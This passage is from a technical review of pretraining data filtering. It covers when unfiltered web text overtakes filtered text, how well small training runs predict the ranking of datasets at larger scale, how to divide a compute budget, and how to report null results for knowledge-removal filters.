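Mohri and colleagues tested whether DCLM-Baseline did worse only because 14 million tokens are too few for any large model. They enlarged it to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and the unfiltered sample and the looser filters still did better with enough training.

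### Why bad text does so little harm

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of text that were worse than anything a filter normally removes: random strings of letters, and additional web documents with their words in random order. Both kinds hurt the smallest models, but the damage shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, most of the datasets with shuffled documents eventually beat the original sample. A model can still learn from a scrambled page that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together. Because the shuffled documents were new ones, the experiment shows only that a large model can learn something from new shuffled text, not that shuffling is harmless.

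Their explanation is that a large model has room to handle good and bad text separately, whereas in a small model the two compete for the same parameters. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If r measures the model's capacity and σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the importance of the tasks in descending order, the lowest error above unavoidable noise is

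σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

Junk text adds tasks for the model to learn. A model with little capacity may learn a junk task instead of a useful one, but once its capacity r is at least the number of tasks, the error is zero and the junk does no harm. This shows that the explanation is possible, though real language models are far more complicated.

Text that is wrong is a different matter from text that is merely bad. A model that often encounters the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. In a second simplified model, Mohri and colleagues calculate how much a filter lowers the loss on a question's correct answer:

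gain = −ln[p + (1 − p) × w/c]

Here p is the share of the relevant text that supports the correct answer, c is the fraction of this correct text the filter keeps, and w is the fraction of wrong text it keeps. The filter helps only if w is smaller than c. A very strict filter can fail to meet this condition by deleting almost all of the correct text.

To estimate how much of the crawl is wrong, they searched it for rare keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge the documents. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, so p is about 94%. At that level, even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.07. However, most of the documents neither supported nor contradicted the answer. The search also covered only a few subjects with distinctive vocabulary, so it would be risky to assume the same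 about content such as medical advice.

### The estimate for a full web crawl

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens to test whether the result depended on the sample being tiny. They compared unfiltered text with only one of the five filters, RefinedWeb, because testing all five would have taken too much compute.

With the one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text still overtook filtered text on larger samples, but the training required grew faster than the sample. Overtaking took about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion, or roughly 0.7, 6 and 100 billion training tokens. A sample 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text on the largest sample.

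The researchers extended this pattern to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio of the recent model DeepSeek V4, and then assuming four passes over the data. Both estimates put the crossing point near 10³⁰ operations. The researchers cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest current pretraining runs, about 2,000 times less, and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

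The agreement between the two estimates is only limited evidence that they are right. Under the usual formula for training compute, 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the crawl. With four passes, the same compute would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates also extrapolate from the same measurements, which cover a 15-fold range of sample sizes, by another factor of 24,000. In some cases the researchers estimated the crossing point from runs that stopped before reaching it. The figure of 10³⁰ is therefore best taken as a sign that filtering will remain useful for at least several years.

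Mohri and colleagues list other limits. They tested ordinary dense models without later training and weighted all documents equally. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might be less stable on unfiltered text. Synthetic text could postpone the crossing point by adding to the supply of good tokens. The crawl ends before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text. A full crawl also has more duplicates than a small sample. Finally, they could not test every filter, and a very light one that removes only obvious junk might still beat no filter.

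### Whether the two repetition studies conflict

Fang and colleagues recommend a strict filter with repetition, while Mohri and colleagues found that using no filter eventually works best. Differences in how scarce the text was explain most of this disagreement. Fang and colleagues' 12.6-billion-parameter models, trained with ten passes, had 25 billion distinct tokens, or two per parameter. Mohri and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline text with 0.014 distinct tokens per parameter, about 140 times fewer. Fang and colleagues expected their result to reverse when text is that scarce.

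Real training runs could fall on either side. Suppose a company trains a dense model with a trillion parameters on DCLM-Baseline. At the compute-optimal ratio, the model needs 20 trillion tokens, or about five passes over the dataset, which is within the range where repetition worked well. At 600 tokens per parameter, it would need 158 passes. No published experiment covers that many passes at a model size near that. In the first study, repetition did less harm when there were more tokens per parameter, but this was shown only over the range tested.

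The studies also differed in their main measure, which was benchmark accuracy for Fang and colleagues and loss for Mohri and colleagues. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that filtering with a quality classifier improves scores on downstream tasks but does not necessarily help a model predict the high-quality text that the classifier was trained to recognize. Accuracy may therefore favour strict filters more than loss does. This probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, since the benchmark results of Mohri and colleagues showed the same pattern as their loss results, but researchers who report only one measure cannot tell whether the choice of measure affected their result.

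### Choosing a filter from small experiments

Comparing filters at only one small model size can lead developers to choose a filter that is not the best at the size they plan to train. In the largest study of this problem, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of web text. Some versions had been filtered or deduplicated, and others had been rewritten by a language model. The ranking of the datasets depended on scale and on whether compute or text was the limiting resource.

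Changing the data alters the slope of the loss curve as well as its height. If the curves for two filters have slightly different exponents, they must cross somewhere. Suppose a strict filter gives 5% lower loss than a loose one in a small experiment, after subtracting the part no model can remove, but loss falls faster with more training text under the loose filter. If the exponents differ by 0.02, the strict filter's advantage disappears after 11 times as much text (1.05^(1/0.02) ≈ 11). If they differ by 0.01, it disappears after 131 times as much. A small error in estimating the slope can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong filter for a large run.

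Ardalani and colleagues also found that the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter varied by orders of magnitude between their datasets. In the benchmark-targeted study, the ratio was nearly the same for every selection method. Ardalani and colleagues' newer study covered a wider range of changes to the data, including text rewritten as textbooks and as questions and answers, which may explain some of the difference. Until the disagreement is resolved, using one ratio for every dataset could put some filters at a disadvantage.

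Small experiments are still useful despite these results. Li, Fang and colleagues found high correlations between small and large runs when every run had the same surplus of raw text, and decision accuracy can show how often small models rank two datasets correctly. But a test with unlimited fresh text is weak evidence for how a filter will perform in a run that exhausts its supply. If the final model will pass over the filtered data ten times, the small models should too, which means shrinking the filtered dataset along with the training run. Researchers also need to test several model sizes to see whether a filter's advantage grows or shrinks. Even then, they should extrapolate cautiously, because *InfoLaw* (2026) found that conventional scaling formulas work well without repetition but become less reliable with repeated text and quality selection.

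A random sample doesn't accurately represent a larger dataset, because it contains a smaller share of duplicates. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of documents were near-duplicates in a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a smaller crawl, compared with 83% in a version built from 20 times as much data. They then drew two samples of 138 billion tokens from the full dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on a random sample scored 42.2% on MMLU, while the model trained on a sample that preserved the original proportion of duplicates scored 25.1%, about what random guessing would score.

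## What small runs predict about large ones, and how to divide a fixed compute budget

Because the ranking of filters can change with scale, developers who choose a filter with small models will sometimes pick the wrong one. Researchers can measure how often this happens only by training the large models as well. A few groups have done so, with large models of about a billion parameters.

### Decision accuracy

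Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that small models rank in the same order as large models do. Suppose that a developer trains a small model and a large model on each of three datasets, and they get these benchmark scores:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 41% |
| B | 30% | 42% |
| C | 28% | 36% |

A scores higher than B in the small models but lower in the large ones. Both score higher than C at both sizes. The small models therefore rank two of the three pairs correctly, for a decision accuracy of 67%.

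Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, however large the loss from ranking it wrongly. Here the developer would choose A and lose one point compared with B, whereas mistakenly choosing C would lose six. Decision accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between datasets, so small models can have a perfect score even if they show much smaller differences than large models do.

### DataDecide

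Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of this kind, *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, using 14 sizes from 4 million to about one billion parameters, 25 corpora, and three random seeds for each combination. This took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. The corpora include well-known collections such as C4 and DCLM-Baseline, stricter and looser quality filters, mixtures, and copies of the Dolma collection without its code or its Reddit posts. Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio.

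Magnusson and colleagues based the correct ranking on the one-billion-parameter models' average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks in cloze format. They averaged three seeds because single runs varied. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two points on most benchmarks. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points and would have to exceed 5.5 points to be distinguishable from seed noise. The drops of roughly 8 to 12 points that O'Brien and colleagues found on WMDP with their two main filters exceed this threshold, but their differences of up to 1.8 points on MMLU fall below it.

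Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs of corpora correctly, getting about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong. By the usual formula, each small run used about 2% of the compute of a one-billion-parameter run, so small runs on all 25 corpora used about half the compute of a single large run.

Decision accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. For the same compute, training a small model to completion and partly training a larger one gave similar accuracy.

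Magnusson and colleagues also tried to improve on this by extrapolating from several small sizes. For each corpus, their standard method fits one curve from compute C to loss on the benchmark, and another from that loss to accuracy:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Extrapolation uses results from smaller models to predict each corpus's accuracy at the large size, then picks the corpus with the highest prediction. None of the eight versions tested made better decisions than ranking the corpora at one small size with the same compute. In principle, extrapolation should do better, because it can predict that one corpus will overtake another. But the standard version's predictions were wrong by 3.1 points on average, even when it used every size below the target, and an error that large could easily reverse the ranking of two corpora with similar scores. Some of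 the error is unavoidable, since Heineman and colleagues found that extrapolations tend to be less accurate on benchmarks where the large model's own score is noisy.

It is unclear how many of the mistakes came from real crossings. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves for two corpora cross, but noise can also make curves cross. If most pairs really changed places, a ranking at one size could not be right for 80% of them.

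### Which benchmarks small models can predict

The 80% figure is for the average of the ten benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much easier to predict than others. Small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models used. MMLU also took little compute to predict, because scores in the cloze format were similar across seeds. HellaSwag took much more. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, only partly trained copies of the target models predicted the ranking better than guessing.

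Ranking the corpora by the probability the small models gave to the correct answer, rather than by their accuracy, helped on about half the benchmarks. With this measure, decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag using 0.01% of the target compute, roughly what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. The measure also worked on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, where the small models' accuracy had been useless for ranking the corpora.

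On two mathematics benchmarks, the small models' probabilities did not predict which large models would solve more problems, and decision accuracy stayed close to guessing. The same probabilities did predict the probabilities that the large models gave to correct solutions, with a decision accuracy above 80%. A study that measures probability at both sizes may therefore show good agreement between small and large models but still be little help to a developer choosing a dataset for mathematics.

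Probability measures also lose their advantage as the small models approach the size of the target. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, plain accuracy tended to overtake them, and their decision accuracy sometimes fell. Accuracy is therefore the better choice for researchers who can train models close to the target size.

The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted how corpora would rank about as well as the probability of the right answer did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how much text on the subject a model has trained on. If so, a probability measure may rank corpora well only because it detects familiarity with a subject's wording. That would be a problem for studies of removal filters, because a filter reduces this familiarity along with knowledge.

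### How closely the effects of data agree across sizes

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, compared losses instead of rankings. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets at the compute-optimal ratio. Six datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. They then checked on six test sets whether the datasets that gave a low loss in a small model also gave a low loss in the largest one.

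Models with 57 million parameters generally agreed closely with the largest model, with 175 times less compute. At 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, agreement was still high on four test sets but weaker on SQuAD, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions. The weaker agreement on TriviaQA is discouraging because, of the six test sets, it is probably the closest to a test of the factual knowledge that removal filters target.

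The study also found that some of the small models answered no better than chance on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, yet their losses still closely followed those of the largest model. Loss can therefore show which dataset is better for a task even when the baseline model is too weak for accuracy to show it.

Ten datasets is a small sample, though, and some were very different from each other. A dataset that gives a high loss at every model size raises the correlation, even when the small models' losses rank similar datasets in the wrong order.

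Khaddaj and colleagues found a much narrower limit when they used small models to choose individual documents. They estimated how much each document would improve performance on a particular test, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on the most useful ones. The models making the estimates had 125 to 760 million parameters. The final model's accuracy on LAMBADA and SQuAD began to fall once the estimating model used only a quarter of its compute, which corresponds to half its size if both are trained at the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters. Selected text still gave better results than random text in every case.

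A small model using 175 times less compute than the large one could still help compare whole datasets, but when it selected individual documents, results began to suffer at a fourfold gap. The two experiments used different measures, which may explain part of the difference. Averaging over a whole dataset probably also hides many errors that matter when each document needs its own estimate. A developer who wanted to remove every document that teaches a dangerous skill, whatever its topic, might need a filtering model nearly as large as the final one.

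### How the settings of a small run change the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by model size and used the same values for all 25 corpora. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue against using the same settings for every dataset, because a company adjusts the settings to its dataset before a large run. They think researchers should ask which dataset gives the best model after tuning.

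Their simplest experiment compares DCLM-Baseline with a version filtered more strictly for repetitive documents. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each, at two similar, commonly used learning rates. At the lower rate, the original dataset gave a lower loss and higher benchmark scores. At the slightly higher rate, the more strictly filtered version did better on both. These results are averages over three seeds, so one lucky run can't explain the reversal.

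An approximation for a single training step suggests why. If η is the learning rate,

change in test loss ≈ −η × a + (η²/2) × b

Here a measures how well a step that improves predictions of the training text also improves predictions of the test text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Sharp curvature makes large steps overshoot. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 10, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 6. With a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0087. With a rate of 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06. Which dataset is better therefore depends on the learning rate.

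Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ranking datasets with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal, so that the second term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, using small models from three families to predict how the datasets would rank for a 774-million-parameter model. They tuned the larger model separately for each dataset, trying six learning rates, four batch sizes and three levels of weight decay. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at normal learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001.

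Wang and colleagues call the lower rank correlation, 0.75, modest, but it is not far from the decision accuracy of about 80% that Magnusson and colleagues call a strong baseline. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.92 to about 88%. The comparison is loose because one study ranked datasets by loss and the other by benchmark accuracy. Still, the two groups seem to disagree more about how good 80% is than about how well ordinary small runs work. Wang and colleagues also found that when a developer tried only the few datasets that small models ranked highest at normal learning rates, the best of them could have a loss more than 0.25 above that of the best dataset overall.

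The problem affects quality filtering. Wang and colleagues made six mixtures of web pages, combining pages that a simple model of Wikipedia text predicted fairly well with pages it predicted badly. They trained one-billion-parameter models on each mixture and measured loss on the Pile, a varied collection of text. At a high learning rate, the mixture with 70% better-predicted pages had the lowest loss. After tuning, the 50% mixture had the lowest loss, more than 0.05 below that of the 70% mixture. A developer who used one high learning rate throughout would have filtered too strictly.

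Other settings mattered less. With small learning rates, the rank correlation stayed above 0.90 across the batch sizes and levels of weight decay tested. It stayed above 0.85 as the number of tokens per parameter varied from 20 to 160, though this test covered only 14 datasets. Small runs could also stop early, since a 70-million-parameter model at a very low learning rate predicted the ranking with a correlation above 0.95 after about 27% of its training.

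A very low learning rate is less suitable for testing a removal filter. The ranking at such a rate, by Wang and colleagues' explanation, depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles the test text. Deleting medical documents makes a corpus less like medical papers by design, so the run would confirm the deletion without showing what a properly trained model would know. A model trained at such a low rate would also learn too little to answer questions. It would be better to train the baseline and filtered models at two or three ordinary learning rates and see whether the difference between them stays about the same.

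All of these experiments made a single pass over the data, and Wang and colleagues leave repeated data to future work. The number of passes is hard to choose using small models. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating some Wikipedia-derived text 36 times worked better than repeating it 24 times at 35 million parameters, but worse at 80 million.

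### Ranking datasets and measuring one filter

Most of this evidence concerns how well small models rank datasets. Researchers who study removal filtering can already expect a model trained without medical text to be worse at medicine than the baseline, so they usually need to know how much worse. Decision accuracy can be perfect even when small models give a badly wrong estimate of the size of the effect. Suppose that three filters raise the loss on medical papers by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 in a small model, and by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in a large one. The small model ranks the filters correctly but understates their effects by a factor of five to ten. This could well happen, since Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown from filtering grew with model size.

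Rankings are more useful when researchers compare several filters, for example to find which classifier removes the most medicine or which threshold does the least damage to biology. Even then, 80% is probably too optimistic, because the corpora in DataDecide often differ in their main sources, while two versions of a removal filter may disagree about only a few documents in a hundred. Noise can reverse smaller differences more easily. If the measured gap between two small runs has a standard deviation of one point, a true gap of one point will have the right sign in the measurements 84% of the time. With a true gap of a quarter of a point, this falls to 60%.

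DataDecide contains a few comparisons that are closer to removal filtering. It includes five versions of Dolma 1.7: the complete collection and copies without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit, and without a set of instruction data. These give ten pairs, and the models are public, so anyone could calculate the decision accuracy for those pairs alone. It would be more useful to measure how much scores drop at all 14 model sizes, for example on programming tests when code is removed.

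The target models are also small. A one-billion-parameter model in DataDecide took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train. Each model in the weapons-biology study took about 32 times as many, and the largest current pretraining runs take roughly 700,000 times as many as the DataDecide model, by the estimate Mohri and colleagues cite. Li, Fang and colleagues' comparison of data selection methods extends to 6.9 billion parameters, but it covers only ten methods and uses plenty of fresh text. These studies give no direct evidence that the same rankings would hold in a frontier model.

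### What one budget can buy

In the weapons-biology study, one model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ = 2.3 × 10²² operations, so a baseline and one filtered model together take about 4.6 × 10²². A compute-optimal model with 1.8 billion parameters takes about 3.9 × 10²⁰. With the compute needed for the large pair, researchers could train about 117 of these smaller models.

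They could also train complete series of models. Training all six of Rathi and Radford's sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, takes only about 1.4 times as much compute as training the largest alone. The budget would cover about 80 such series, for example eight versions of the text with ten seeds each. The eight versions could be the unfiltered text, a random-deletion control and the output of one filter at six thresholds.

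| Plan | What the budget buys | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large pair | Two models with 6.9 billion parameters | The effect of one filter on question benchmarks at one size, possibly even in a rare subject | Variation between seeds, other thresholds, any trend with size |
| Many medium models | 117 models with 1.8 billion parameters | The average effect of several filters on questions about a common subject, such as medicine | Rare subjects, any trend with size |
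| Many series | 80 series of six sizes, up to 1.8 billion parameters | A trend with size, with several thresholds and seeds, measured mainly by loss | What the smaller models could answer, and whether the trend continues |
| Half and half | Two models with 4.9 billion parameters, and 40 series | A trend in loss, and one check with questions in a larger model | Variation between seeds in the larger pair |

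The plans differ most in the subjects they can study. Models with 1.8 billion parameters were large enough to test medicine, but they would probably score close to chance on WMDP's biology questions. Training 117 of them would not change that, because extra seeds make an estimate more precise without improving any model's knowledge of biology. A study that needs question scores on a rare subject therefore has little choice but to train at least one pair of large models.

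For most other purposes, the half-and-half plan seems best. Researchers can use the smaller models to choose the classifier and threshold that give the best trade-off between the forget and retain domains, and to estimate how much results vary between seeds. They then test the chosen filter once in the larger pair. At 80 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as in the weapons-biology study, half of the budget is enough to train two models with 4.9 billion parameters on 390 billion tokens each. The plan only works if the small runs come first and the researchers don't change the filter after seeing the large result.

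When several filters share a baseline, the baseline needs more runs than any single filter because its errors affect every comparison. If every run is equally noisy, comparisons between k filters and the baseline are most precise when the baseline gets √k times as many runs as each filter. With four filters and 18 runs, this means six baseline runs and three for each filter. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between a filter and the baseline then has a standard deviation of σ × √(1/6 + 1/3), or 0.71σ, which is half what it would be with one run of each.

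These figures count only the arithmetic of training, not the work of labelling and filtering the text or testing hundreds of models. Small models also tend to use hardware less efficiently, so 80 series would take somewhat more hardware time than the calculation suggests.

### Training and testing the baseline first

Every comparison needs a baseline, so training it first uses no extra compute. If a 6.9-billion-parameter baseline scores near chance on the planned tests, the researchers still have half their compute budget. They can train it for longer, start again with a corpus that contains more text on the subject, or drop the question benchmarks and study loss in smaller models.

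The baseline must score far enough above chance for the test to detect the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a filter that removes half of the model's knowledge, using 1,200 independent four-option questions. If the only sources of error are the choice of questions and the models' guesses, the true drop must be about 5.4 points. The baseline must then score about 10.8 points above chance, or roughly 36%. Variation between training runs raises the score it needs. If the baseline scores only 30%, the study should not go ahead with that test alone, even if 30% is significantly above chance.

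Before training the filtered model, the researchers should write down how they will judge it, including the tests for the forget and retain domains, the question format, the checkpoints whose scores they will average, and the largest loss they would accept in the retain domain. Each choice made after seeing the results gives them another chance to find the effect they hope for. For example, they are more likely to sincerely believe that the cloze format is the better measure after the cloze scores have made the filter look good.

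Researchers can use the baseline to choose tests, but reusing the same baseline run for the comparison biases the result. Suppose a baseline has learned nothing about a subject and takes 20 tests of it, each with 470 four-option questions. The standard error on each test is about two points, so the highest of the 20 scores will average about 28.7% by luck. If the researchers keep only that test, a filtered model that has also learned nothing about the subject will score about 25%, and the filter will appear to have lowered accuracy by nearly four points when it had no effect.

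A second baseline run with a different seed mostly avoids this, since lucky guesses are less likely to repeat. Researchers can also use the DataDecide models to choose tests, since anyone can run a new test on them and see at what model size the scores begin to differ between corpora.

### Reporting results that show no effect

When a comparison shows no significant drop, the report should give the smallest drop the experiment could reliably have detected. Suppose the baseline scores 33% on 1,200 four-option questions and the filtered model scores 32%. If the scores are independent, the true drop would have to be about 5.4 points to give an 80% chance of a significant result. The baseline is only 8 points above chance, so the experiment could reliably detect a filter's effect only if the filter removed at least two thirds of the knowledge.

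The 95% interval for the drop runs from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.7, so the filter may have removed nothing or more than half of what the model knew. A reader told only that "filtering had no significant effect" would probably conclude that the filter failed. Publishing the interval takes no extra work and lets other researchers combine the result with their own, which they can't do if the study reports only that the difference was not significant.

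Leaving out such results misleads readers. Suppose a filter lowers the true score by one point on each of 20 independent tests, and each measured difference has a standard error of two points. Only drops larger than 3.9 points are significant. On average, one or two of the 20 tests will show a drop that large, and the average drop on those tests will be about 4.8 points. A paper that reported only the significant drops would make the filter look almost five times as effective as it is. Even if the filter did nothing, the chance of finding at least one significant drop among the 20 tests would be 40%.

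In the retain domain, the same habit makes a filter look safer than it is. Researchers may drop a noisy biology test because its result seems implausible, and they are more likely to find a result implausible when it shows damage. They should report every test they ran and give the results with and without any they think are poor.

Evaluating a metric on the same benchmarks used to choose it can make it look better than it is, as Patel and colleagues' results illustrate. When they chose the best of their 80 proxy metrics this way, its average rank correlation with the models' scores was 0.62. When they chose a metric on some benchmarks and evaluated it on others, the correlation was 0.54. For combinations of three metrics, it fell from 0.88 to 0.78. They used fewer models to choose the metrics when the benchmarks were separate, which may explain part of the decline. Researchers studying a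 filter can make the same check by choosing their tests and thresholds with one set of training runs, then estimating the filter's effect with new runs.
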